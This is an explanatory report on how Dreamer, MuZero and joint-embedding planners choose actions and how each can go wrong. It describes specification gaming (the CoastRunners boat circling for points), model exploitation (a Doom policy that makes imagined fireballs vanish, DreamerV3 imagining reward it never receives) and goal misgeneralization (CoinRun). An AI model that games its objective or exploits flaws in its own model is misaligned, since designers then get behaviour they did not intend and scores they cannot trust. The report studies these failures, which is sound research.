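# What specification gaming in Dreamer and MuZero agents shows about joint-embedding planners

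## How do Dreamer, MuZero and joint-embedding planners choose actions?

A world model is a learned model that takes a description of the present and a candidate action and predicts a description of the next moment. Feeding each prediction back in with another action produces a chain of predictions called a rollout. Rollouts are fast and can't damage anything, so a robot arm can try thousands of movements in its model before it makes one on the table. Dreamer, MuZero and joint-embedding planners all run rollouts on vectors rather than images. A network first compresses each camera frame or game screen into a vector called a latent state (or embedding), and the world model predicts the next one.

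Dreamer and MuZero are reinforcement learning agents, which learn from reward, a number that the environment returns as they act, such as points in a game. Both learn to predict reward and favour actions that lead to more of it. Joint-embedding planners are given a picture of the desired result instead of a reward, and they search for actions whose predicted outcome is close to that picture in the embedding space. Their name comes from the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA network predicts the embedding of a future observation instead of the observation itself.

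Reward-driven agents have a much longer record than joint-embedding planners. In *From Generation to Simulation*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) sorted 163 papers that implement a world model and counted 29 in the group that includes Dreamer and 5 in the joint-embedding group. Their survey concentrates on models that generate observations, so it probably undercounts joint-embedding papers. This imbalance is much of the reason for asking what the failures of reward-driven agents predict about joint-embedding planners.

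### A common notation

Let $o_0$ be the current observation and $z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0)$ its latent state. A predictor $f$ rolls this state forward under actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$:

$$\hat z_{k+1} = f(\hat z_k, a_k), \qquad \hat z_0 = z_0$$

The hat marks a prediction, and $H$ stands for the number of predicted steps. (Several of the real systems also feed in a few past frames, or a running memory of them.)

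Dreamer and MuZero add two learned parts that do the scoring. A reward model predicts the reward $\hat r_k$ at each step. A value function, or critic, $V(\hat z)$ estimates all the reward still to come from a state onward. Together they give a rollout its predicted return:

$$G_H = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \hat r_k + \gamma^H V(\hat z_H)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, set slightly below 1, makes later reward count for less. DreamerV3 uses 0.997, and so does MuZero on Atari games.

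### DreamerV3: practice first, then act without looking ahead

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. To choose an action, DreamerV3 uses an encoder and a recurrent memory to turn the current frame into a latent state. A policy network (the actor) then outputs a probability for each action, and the program samples one. It does no rollout or search when it makes this choice.

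The looking ahead all happens in training, which runs alongside the play:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward it got.
2. The world model trains on stored sequences. It learns to predict the next latent state, to reconstruct the input from the latent state, to predict the reward and to predict whether the episode continues.
3. Starting from stored moments, the world model and the actor generate rollouts of 16 steps. The environment plays no part in them.
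4. The reward model scores every step, and the critic estimates what would follow after the last one.
5. The actor's weights shift towards actions that turned out better than the critic had estimated. A small bonus for randomness keeps it from settling too early.

Steps 3 to 5 are imagination training. With $\theta$ for the weights of the policy $\pi_\theta$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{a_k \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, G_H \,\big], \qquad H = 16$$

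This formula is a simplification. DreamerV3 uses a weighted average of returns that switch to the critic's estimate at different steps, rescales the result and adds the randomness bonus. But the formula does show that the score is built entirely from the outputs of trained networks. Real rewards affect the actor only indirectly. They are used to train the reward model, and they enter an extra critic loss that Hafner and colleagues compute on stored sequences. That loss has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the loss on imagined sequences.

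The critic accounts for more of the return than the formula may suggest. At $\gamma = 0.997$, $\gamma^{16}$ is about 0.95, so if reward came in at a steady rate, the 16 imagined steps would account for only about 5% of the discounted total and the critic for the rest. Saying that Dreamer "plans 16 steps ahead" is therefore accurate for its rollouts but misleading about its objective, which also includes rewards hundreds of steps later, all estimated by the critic.

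### MuZero: a new search for every move

MuZero looks ahead at decision time by searching in a model it has learned, without being given the rules of the game for its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it as a successor to AlphaZero, which searches through possible continuations using the actual rules.

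The model returns three things at each predicted step: the reward $\hat r$, the value $V$ and a policy prior $P$, which is a guess at which actions deserve attention. Training compares these three with what really happened or with what the search concluded, over five predicted steps:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\big(\text{reward error}_k + \text{value error}_k + \text{policy error}_k\big) + \text{a penalty on large weights}$$

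No term in MuZero's training loss requires the latent state to reconstruct the screen or match the true state of the game. The latent state can encode anything that yields the right predictions of reward, value and policy, so it is unclear how accurate the model remains for moves the agent would not normally make.

One decision then goes as follows. The encoder turns recent observations into a root state. MuZero runs a number of simulations, 50 per decision in Atari and 800 in the board games. Each simulation walks down a tree of predicted states and at every known state $z$ picks the action that maximises

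$$Q(z,a) + c\,P(z,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Here $N(z,a)$ counts how often the search has already tried $a$ in $z$, and $Q(z,a)$ is the average predicted return of those tries, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second term favours actions that the policy prior rates highly and the search has rarely tried; its influence shrinks with every visit. (The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and barely moves within 800 simulations.) When the walk arrives at a state that is new to the tree, the model computes its reward, value and policy prior, and the search passes the resulting return back up the path and updates the averages. In a game for one player, the quantity that the search tries to make large at the root is

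$$\max_{a_0} \; Q(z_0,a_0), \qquad Q(z_0,a_0) = \frac{1}{N(z_0,a_0)} \sum_{i} G^{(i)}_{H_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the simulations that began with $a_0$, and $H_i$ is the depth at which simulation $i$ stopped. MuZero does not take this maximum literally. It samples an action according to the visit counts, which pile up on actions with a high $Q$, and sharpens that choice as training goes on. It then executes the one action, observes the result and starts a fresh search. The visit counts also serve as the training target for the policy prior, so each search improves the guesses that steer later ones.

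AlphaZero used the rules of the game to exclude illegal moves everywhere in its search tree. MuZero can do this only at the root. Deeper in the tree, only the network's learned predictions keep the search from following an illegal move or continuing past the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues say in the MuZero paper's appendix that this works because the network quickly learns to give no weight to actions that never occur in its training data.

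### Joint-embedding planners: search for the picture

A joint-embedding planner starts with two images, the present one and a goal image $o_g$. It encodes both with the same encoder and looks for the action sequence whose predicted end state lies nearest to the goal:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \big\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \big\rVert, \qquad z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g)$$

This formula contains neither $\hat r$ nor $V$. It depends only on the final predicted state and adds no penalty for anything that happens along the way.

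Three joint-embedding planners recur in this report. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, an existing image network, as a frozen encoder and trains only a predictor on top. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner introduced in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), also uses a frozen encoder, which was first trained on a large collection of video. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. To measure distance to the goal, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel use the squared Euclidean distance between the predicted and goal embeddings, while V-JEPA 2-AC sums the absolute differences between them.

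To find the best sequence, all three use the cross-entropy method (CEM), a search by repeated sampling. With the settings that Maes and colleagues chose for Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, it runs like this:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.
2. Roll each one forward in the model and compute the distance between its end state and the goal.
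3. Keep the 30 sequences with the smallest distance.
4. Fit a new bell-shaped distribution to those 30, and sample again around them.
5. Stop after 30 rounds and take the mean of the last distribution as the plan.

That comes to 9,000 candidate plans for one planning step. CEM needs only scores, not gradients, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and it gets harder to use as the number of action dimensions grows.

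The planner then executes the start of the plan, takes a new observation and plans again. This is called replanning, or model-predictive control in engineering. It limits the damage from a wrong prediction because the new observation replaces the predicted state. When Zhou and colleagues added replanning to DINO-WM, success rose from 80% to 98% in a maze, from 74% to 96% in a task of passing through a door in a wall, and from 86% to 90% in Push-T. If each figure rests on 50 start-and-goal pairs, as their main results do, the Push-T gain is two episodes. The choice of optimiser made more difference. When they replaced CEM with gradient descent to minimise the same distance, without replanning, success fell to 22% in the maze and 28% in Push-T.

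The papers use the same word for replanning, but how often the systems do it varies a lot. V-JEPA 2-AC executes only the first action of each plan before planning again. LeWorldModel plans 5 model steps, each a block of 5 actions, and executes all 25 actions before getting a new observation. Its evaluation episodes last at most 50 actions, so it can plan at most twice and correct course once.

V-JEPA 2-AC has no value function to estimate outcomes beyond its planning horizon, so someone had to divide the task of picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere into intermediate goals by hand. In the timed robot experiments, it planned one step ahead, with 800 samples and 10 rounds of CEM, and took about 16 seconds per action. For pick-and-place, it needed three goal images, which showed the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. It pursued the first for 4 time steps,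 the second for 10 and the last for 4. *V-JEPA 2* gives pick-and-place without intermediate images as an example of a task that requires longer planning, because greedily reducing the distance to the final image does not solve it. The designers also limited each action to about 13 centimetres of movement, because large actions were relatively unlike those in the model's training data.

In a plot of the cost of possible movements for one reaching task, the lowest point lay in the right direction but at about half the correct distance. This error is mild for a robot that takes one step and then looks again, but a planner that commits to a longer sequence of movements has less chance to correct it.

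Planners other than these three also use goal distance. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and a third planner, PLDM, as all minimising a cost of this type. LeCun's 2022 design has a richer built-in cost, and whether that cost would keep a system safe is a separate dispute. The planners that researchers have tested, at least the four named here, use a simpler cost.

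### The systems compared

| System | What scores the future | What the optimiser adjusts | Source of the data | Horizon | Does a value function extend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues | Learned reward model and critic | A policy, during training | The agent's own play | 16 imagined steps, in training only | Yes |
| MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues | Learned reward and value | The next action, by tree search; also a policy prior, during training | The agent's own play | As deep as the tree grows in 50 or 800 simulations | Yes |
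| DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues | Squared distance to the goal embedding | An action sequence | Recorded trajectories without reward, many of them random | 5 model steps in the set-up that Maes and colleagues adopted from it | No |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, *V-JEPA 2* | Summed absolute difference from the goal embedding | An action sequence | Under 62 hours of recorded robot-arm video, after general video training | 1 step in the timed robot tests | No |
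| LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues | Squared distance to the goal embedding | An action sequence | 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes per task | 5 model steps, or 25 actions | No |

DreamerV3 and MuZero influence what they learn from, because they train on records of their own behaviour. If they never encounter a reward, they never learn to predict it, which is a failure of exploration. The three joint-embedding planners learn from data recorded beforehand.

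The world model and the objective are also easier to separate than the table suggests. Zhou and colleagues trained DreamerV3's world model on their own reward-free recordings and used it to plan towards goal images. It succeeded in 100% of maze trials, 100% of wall trials, 64% of trials with a two-joint arm and 30% of Push-T trials, compared with 98%, 96%, 92% and 90% for DINO-WM. TD-MPC2, another reward-driven agent, scored zero on all four tasks, which they attributed to its reliance on reward to learn useful latent states. So a goal-distance planner can use a Dreamer-type predictor, with mixed results. A goal-distance planner has no reward model, so it avoids any Dreamer failure that starts there, but there is no obvious reason why changing the objective would remove a failure that starts in the predictor.

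### Three ways to go wrong

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designer wanted. Suppose a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, and some of them discover that hanging up closes a call. They predict correctly that hanging up will raise the count, so the fault is in the count, not in their predictions. In Dreamer and MuZero, the counterpart of the count is the environment's reward, which the reward model may copy perfectly. In a joint-embedding planner, it is the distance $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert$ between the predicted final embedding and the goal embedding, together with the encoder that defines this distance. If the encoder places two scenes close together but the designer cares about the difference between them, the planner can reach the goal embedding without doing what the designer wanted.

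(Joint-embedding training has a very pure case of its own. A network whose only objective is to predict its next embedding can reach zero error by mapping every image to the same vector. Maes and colleagues add a second term to the loss, which pushes the embeddings to spread out like a Gaussian cloud, in order to close off this solution. Without it, every plan would lie at distance zero from every goal.)

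Model exploitation is choosing behaviour that looks good only because the world model is wrong about it. Suppose a navigation app compares thousands of routes on a map that is nearly all correct, but a typing error gives one farm track a motorway speed limit. The app sends the driver down the farm track because a search for the fastest route favours errors that make a route look fast. The driver's aim of arriving soon and the search were both fine, but the map was wrong. In the formulas, the map corresponds to the predictor $f$ and, for Dreamer and MuZero, the learned $\hat r$ and $V$ as well. The amount of searching plausibly matters. Per decision, LeWorldModel scores 9,000 candidates in Push-T and V-JEPA 2-AC scores 8,000, while MuZero runs at most 800 simulations. DreamerV3 runs none, although its actor has already trained against the same model over a very large number of rollouts.

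People often use "reward hacking" for both specification gaming and model exploitation, and the two are easy to confuse when the reward model is learned. Executing the plan shows which has happened. The call-centre worker's count goes up as predicted, while the driver arrives later than predicted. The optimism gap is the amount by which a plan's predicted result exceeds its executed result, and a large gap suggests model exploitation. By this test, an agent that finds an error in its learned reward model is exploiting a model, even though the error concerns reward, because it never receives the predicted reward.

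Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent trained on a correct objective competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. Suppose a pupil practises with a workbook in which the longest answer is always the right one. In the exam the longest answer is often wrong, but the pupil still picks it, quickly and confidently. The pupil learned the wrong goal because the workbook never separated it from the right one, even though neither the marking nor any prediction of the marking was faulty. In Dreamer and MuZero, the policy or the value function can learn a wrong goal in the same way. The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization is an agent in the game CoinRun that was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level. A joint-embedding planner has no policy or value function, and is given its goal as an image when it is used. The encoder is the only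 trained part that helps determine what that goal means, because it determines which features of the image count towards the distance to the goal.

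## What went wrong when policies were trained inside learned models?

The clearest case of model exploitation is older than Dreamer. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game and then tested it in the real game. They used a level of Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player can only dodge. The level has no explicit reward, so they counted the time steps the player survived. An episode stops after 2,100 steps, or about 60 seconds according to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the first version of the paper. Solving the task means surviving more than 750 steps on average over 100 episodes.

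One network compressed each frame into a latent vector. A recurrent network predicted the next latent vector and whether the player would die in the next frame. Both learned from recordings of random play. The policy was a single linear layer that took the latent vector and the recurrent network's memory as input. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of the policy's weights and shifts towards those that score best. Dreamer uses an actor and a critic instead, but its actor is likewise trained on a network's predictions.

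In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from firing a single fireball during some rollouts. If a fireball did begin to form, the policy moved in a way that made it disappear. They point out that the learned model only approximates the game and didn't keep the number of monsters right, so it can have exploits that the game lacks. They also blame the policy's access to the model's memory, which they compare to giving a player the internal state of the game engine. Training can then find movements that push this memory into states that never come up in real play, where the model's predictions are bad. The same worry applies to DreamerV3, because its actor also takes the model's recurrent memory as input.

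In this experiment the model was wrong about the fireballs, but the scoring rule was fine. Ha and Schmidhuber wanted a player that survived, and they set the rule of one point per step by hand, so no network had to learn it.

### Why a noisier model produced a better player

The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over next latent vectors, and the program draws one of them at random. A setting called the temperature controls the draw. At 1 the program samples from the distribution as the network learned it. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest outcomes, and higher ones give unlikely outcomes more of a chance. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

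| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

A random policy survived 210 ± 108 steps in the real game, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard survived 820 ± 58. So at a temperature of 0.10, the policy almost never died in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the game. That difference is small compared with the spread, so it is probably safer to conclude that the policy learned nothing useful from training in this model than that it learned to play badly.

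Raising the temperature plausibly helped in two ways. First, it made new fireballs more likely. Temperature sampling usually raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and then rescales. If the network gives a new fireball a 20% chance of appearing at a given moment, a temperature of 0.10 cuts that to about one in a million, so there are hardly any fireballs to dodge, while 1.15 raises it to 23%. Second, the added noise spoils tricks that depend on an exact sequence of predictions, because the sequence changes each time, whereas real dodging skill still works in most cases. Ha and Schmidhuber report that fireballs in the noisier model moved less predictably and sometimes killed the player through bad luck. The policy trained at 1.15 had therefore practised on a harder game than the real one, which fits its negative optimism gap.

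Raising the temperature too far lowers the real score, which fell back to 753 at 1.30, barely enough to solve the task. Scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so anyone who chose by them would have picked 0.10, the worst of the five settings in the real game. Finding the best setting, 1.15, required testing in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber consider deterministic models especially easy to exploit. This is relevant to joint-embedding planners, whose predictors return a single embedding and have no temperature to raise. Ha and Schmidhuber also say that models that estimate their own uncertainty help to some extent but don't fully solve the problem.

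### DreamerV3 in a maze with rare reward

The most direct evidence about Dreamer itself comes from Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*. He ran DreamerV3 on AntMaze, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and almost never receives a reward. During training he logged the average reward in imagined rollouts and the average reward in the agent's stored experience. These are the means over five runs, with the ratio worked out from them:

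| Steps in the environment | Imagined reward | Reward in stored experience | Ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.65 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 67 | 0.18 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 | 0.15 |

At 500,000 steps, imagined reward was about 50 times the reward in stored experience, while the return in evaluation episodes stayed below 0.05. When Khassanov switched to a version of the maze with dense (frequent) reward, the gap between imagined and stored reward stayed below 0.05. He concludes that sparse reward is the root cause.

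A natural explanation is that a reward model trained almost entirely on zeros gets little correction when it predicts a positive reward somewhere the agent has never been. The actor's training then favours actions that lead to those places, so imagined rollouts visit them more often and the average imagined reward climbs. When rewards are dense, the reward model does get these corrections.

These numbers are weaker evidence than the headline suggests, though. The ratio was 50 both at 100,000 steps and at the end, while the absolute difference grew from about 0.1 to about 1.5. That difference isn't a true optimism gap, because the stored experience includes behavior from older versions of the agent's policy. The low evaluation return is better evidence that something went wrong, but an agent that rarely finds the goal would score close to zero in a sparse-reward maze even if its world model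 had no exploitable errors. Dense reward makes the goal easier to find and the reward easier to predict, so the comparison can't show whether the agent failed to explore or exploited the model.

Khassanov also proposes an early warning. DreamerV3 predicts each latent state from the past alone, then recomputes it using the new frame. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, so a low value means the new frame added little. Khassanov reports that the divergence collapsed about 50,000 steps before the gap opened, with a correlation of −0.91 between the two. But two quantities that drift in opposite directions throughout training will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. His alarm goes off when the divergence drops below 0.5. In his averages, the gap had reached 0.098 by 100,000 steps, when the divergence was still 0.65, so the alarm would have come after the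 gap appeared.

Khassanov proposes three fixes. The first tightens the link between predicted and observed latent states when the KL divergence gets low, the second trains five reward models and penalises states where their predictions differ, and the third replays rewarding experience more often. He projects that together they would make the gap about 14 times smaller, but says he is still validating this. He also measured the gap for THICK, a hierarchical agent, and found it was about 3.7 times smaller than DreamerV3's.

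This is a preprint by a single independent researcher on one family of maze tasks. It is reasonable evidence that DreamerV3 can imagine reward it doesn't get. Establishing how large the effect is or how often it happens would require a replication, preferably one that executes the imagined plans.

### A small gap on a pendulum

Spieler and Behnke (2026) got a different result on another task. *Dream-MPC* adds planning at decision time to the original Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3. The policy proposes a few action sequences, and the planner adjusts each by gradient ascent to increase the predicted return, executes the first action of the best one, and then replans. On Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum upright, they compared predicted with actual returns over three training runs and ten test episodes per run. They call the differences "quite small" and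 conclude that the policy may not be exploiting the model. They suspect that this is due to the short prediction horizon and the replanning.

The two findings are compatible, because Acrobot Swingup has dense reward and Khassanov's gap also nearly vanished with dense reward. Spieler and Behnke's planner also searches very little. It evaluates the world model 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an older agent that plans with CEM. However, their agent did poorly on the task, averaging a return of 147 out of a possible 1,000. If the policy had been exploiting errors in its model, the predicted returns would probably have been high despite these poor results, so the small gap is some evidence that it wasn't.

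This may not carry over to harder tasks. On Dog Run, a task with 38 action dimensions, Spieler and Behnke also found that the value function of TD-MPC2, a reward-driven agent, overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them by the end. In tests with BMPC, a variant of TD-MPC2, episodes in which several value networks disagreed more tended to have lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93.

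Those correlations suggest penalizing disagreement, which Spieler and Behnke tried by adding a penalty to TD-MPC2 at test time. The average score barely changed on one set of control tasks (657 to 652) but fell from 761 to 166 on a set of humanoid tasks, mostly because of a single reaching task. Khassanov's proposed penalty uses disagreement between reward models instead of value networks, so this result doesn't refute it, but it is a good reason to wait for the measurement.

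### How many cases are there?

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of AI systems that surprised their developers. Of the twelve in its chapter on reward hacking, only the one about the Doom agent involves training inside a learned world model. In another of the twelve, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon and hit the same reappearing targets instead of finishing the race, and scored about 20% more than human players on average. A perfect world model would not have prevented this, because it would have correctly predicted that circling scores more.

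The hide-and-seek agents in the collection come closer to the Doom case. They used flaws in a physics engine to surf on boxes and to push ramps out through the walls. The researchers scored them in that same engine, so the tricks improved their scores, whereas the Doom policy lost its advantage as soon as it left the model.

Dharna and colleagues picked their stories for interest, so the fact that one in twelve involves model exploitation doesn't show how common it is. Still, there is little documented evidence of it in Dreamer. Khassanov describes his study, which appeared three years after DreamerV3, as the first systematic characterisation of the gap in that agent. This may be partly because researchers normally report scores from the real environment, where an agent that exploits its model looks just like one that has failed to learn.

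Hafner and colleagues, however, trained DreamerV3 to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a task that Dharna and colleagues describe as having extremely sparse reward. Sparse reward therefore can't be enough on its own to ruin imagination training. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) cites DreamerV3 and its successor Dreamer 4, which extends the method to long tasks learned from recorded data, as strong evidence that imagination training can work. But an agent can exploit its learned model a fair amount along the way and still get a good final score, and that score is little evidence of how accurate the reward model is in places the agent rarely visits.

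### Which errors could a fixed cost remove?

A wrong prediction does harm when it changes which policy looks best. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, build their definition on this. Write $J(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

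$$\hat J(\pi_1) > \hat J(\pi_2) \quad\text{but}\quad J(\pi_1) < J(\pi_2)$$

A model that adds the same bonus to every policy's return has a large optimism gap but still ranks them correctly, so it isn't exploitable in this sense. Khassanov's factor of 50 is therefore not enough to tell whether the model was exploitable. That depends on whether the model predicted a lower return for a better policy.

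Timor and colleagues, who include LeCun, show something similar for reward model errors. Random errors that average to zero make training noisier, but enough rollouts will average them out. A systematic error that is larger for some behaviours than for others pulls the policy towards the overrated behaviour, however many rollouts are added.

They also split the error in a policy's return into a part that comes from the reward model and a part that comes from the dynamics, meaning the prediction of the next state. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ be the largest error of the reward model on any state and action, and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ the largest error in a one-step prediction of the next state. Then

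$$\big|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\;\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

The constants $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how much the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change slightly. The first term comes from the reward model's error, which is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ at every step and so adds up to at most $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}/(1-\gamma)$ after discounting. At DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to 3.3.

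The second term is more complicated because errors in the state feed on themselves. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the predicted and the real state after $t$ steps. A prediction that starts from a slightly wrong state inherits that error, and the policy makes it worse by choosing a slightly different action. Together with the fresh error of each step, this gives

$$\delta_{t+1} \le \varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} + L_f(1+L_\pi)\,\delta_t, \qquad \delta_0 = 0$$

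An error of $\delta_t$ in the state then changes the reward by at most $L_r(1+L_\pi)\,\delta_t$, and the discounted sum of these changes gives the second term.

The result only holds if $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1. At a discount of 0.997, $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ has to stay below about 1.003, so small differences between states can hardly grow from one step to the next. This condition is hard to meet for a walking robot or a game of dodging fireballs, and Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when it fails. Their bound held in all 525 simple test systems they tried, none of which was a Dreamer agent, but in the median system it was about 65 times larger than the real error. The formula also omits the critic, which contributes most of DreamerV3's estimated return and has errors of its own. The bound is useful for separating the sources of error, but much less useful for predicting their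 size.

A fixed cost removes the first term, and a joint-embedding planner has no critic to add value errors. The dynamics error remains. The planner tries out a fixed sequence of actions, which means that no policy is there to react to the wrong states, and the same reasoning gives a simpler bound for the plain, unsquared distance:

$$\Big|\,\lVert \hat z_H - z_g\rVert - \lVert z_H - z_g\rVert\,\Big| \;\le\; \lVert \hat z_H - z_H\rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\left(1 + L_f + \dots + L_f^{H-1}\right)$$

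Here $z_H$ is the embedding of what the camera would actually show after the plan. For a one-step plan, the predicted distance is off by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. For a five-step plan, it can be off by up to 5 times that if $L_f$ is 1, and up to 31 times that if $L_f$ is 2.

A fixed cost function removes the reward model's error, but that may also be the easier error to reduce with more data. In a synthetic environment, Timor and colleagues found that ten times as much training data cut the reward model's error by a factor of about 9 but the dynamics error by only about 22%. They suggest this is because a reward is a single number and a state has many dimensions. However, every training example for the reward model in that experiment had an informative label, whereas almost every label in AntMaze was zero.

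The Doom policy was scored by a fixed rule but still exploited its model's dynamics. (The model also learned to predict death, but that prediction may well have been right, since a player who meets no fireballs would survive.) What happened in AntMaze is less clear. The reward model may have predicted reward in places that have none, which a fixed cost would prevent. Or the world model may have predicted that the robot would reach the goal by an impossible route, such as through a wall, and the reward model correctly rewarded its arrival. A fixed cost would reward that arrival too. Khassanov's average doesn't separate these two errors, and his fixes target both. To separate them, one could execute the imagined actions in the simulator and apply the learned reward model to the states the robot actually reaches. If the predicted reward disappears, the error was in the dynamics, and replacing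 the reward model with a distance would not have helped.

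## How far can MuZero's learned model be trusted?

DreamerV3 trains a decoder that turns latent states back into images, so a person can watch an imagined rollout and compare it with the game. MuZero has no decoder and learns only to predict reward, value and policy, so its model can be excellent for planning even if it doesn't capture what the game looks like. How far the model can be trusted depends on whether it predicts returns correctly, and for which behaviour.

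### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a definition of being right in this sense. Let $v$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. For a policy $\pi$, the Bellman operator turns $v$ into a new estimate by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\big]$$

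Here $A$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in state $s$, and $S'$ is the state that follows. Using the learned model's rewards and transitions instead of the real ones gives a second operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

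Suppose an agent can go left for 5 points or right for 2, and its policy always goes left. A model that predicts 5 for left is value equivalent for that policy, whatever it predicts for right. An incorrect prediction of 0 for right is harmless, but if the model predicts 50, a planner that considers both actions will go right and collect 2 points instead of 5.

Adding policies and functions to the two sets rules out more wrong models, until only the true one is left. If the number of actions is finite, the set of policies is large enough for this when, for every state and action, it contains a policy that takes that action in that state. An agent that is settling on a good strategy moves away from this condition because it stops taking most actions.

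*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same group, requires only that the model give each policy in $\Pi$ its correct value function. Many unfaithful models pass this test even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, because their predictions about things that never affect reward, such as a background, can be wrong. Planning with any model that passes finds an optimal policy, provided $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy. If only the best policy is missing, the model may undervalue it and the planner may choose a worse one. Grimm and colleagues also connected the theory to MuZero by showing that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error they define.

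Ignoring irrelevant detail has benefits. *MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) removed the reconstruction objective from DreamerV3 and trained the latent states to predict rewards, values and past actions instead. On control tasks with unrelated video as the background, the MuDreamer agent performed better than DreamerV3, which used its capacity to model the background.

Training with MuZero's loss can also settle on wrong values if the model draws its next state at random, even when the data cover every situation, as Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. The expected squared error of a random prediction includes its variance, so training favours models whose predicted values vary too little. MuZero avoids this problem because its own model is deterministic. But noise protected the Doom policy from its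 model's errors, and a MuZero-type loss would favour models with less of it.

### Testing the model on unfamiliar behaviour

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far value equivalence holds in practice. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, for 100,000, 1 million and 500,000 steps respectively. For a given state and a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the real reward with the predicted one:

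$$\text{error} = \left|\, \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_k - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k \hat r_k \,\right|$$

This leaves out the value network, so it tests only the model's transitions and rewards.

The model should be most accurate for the policy that collected its training data. For that policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest ones, which were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Training had unrolled the models over the same numbers of steps. So MuZero's model falls short of value equivalence even for the policy that generated its data, over horizons it was trained on.

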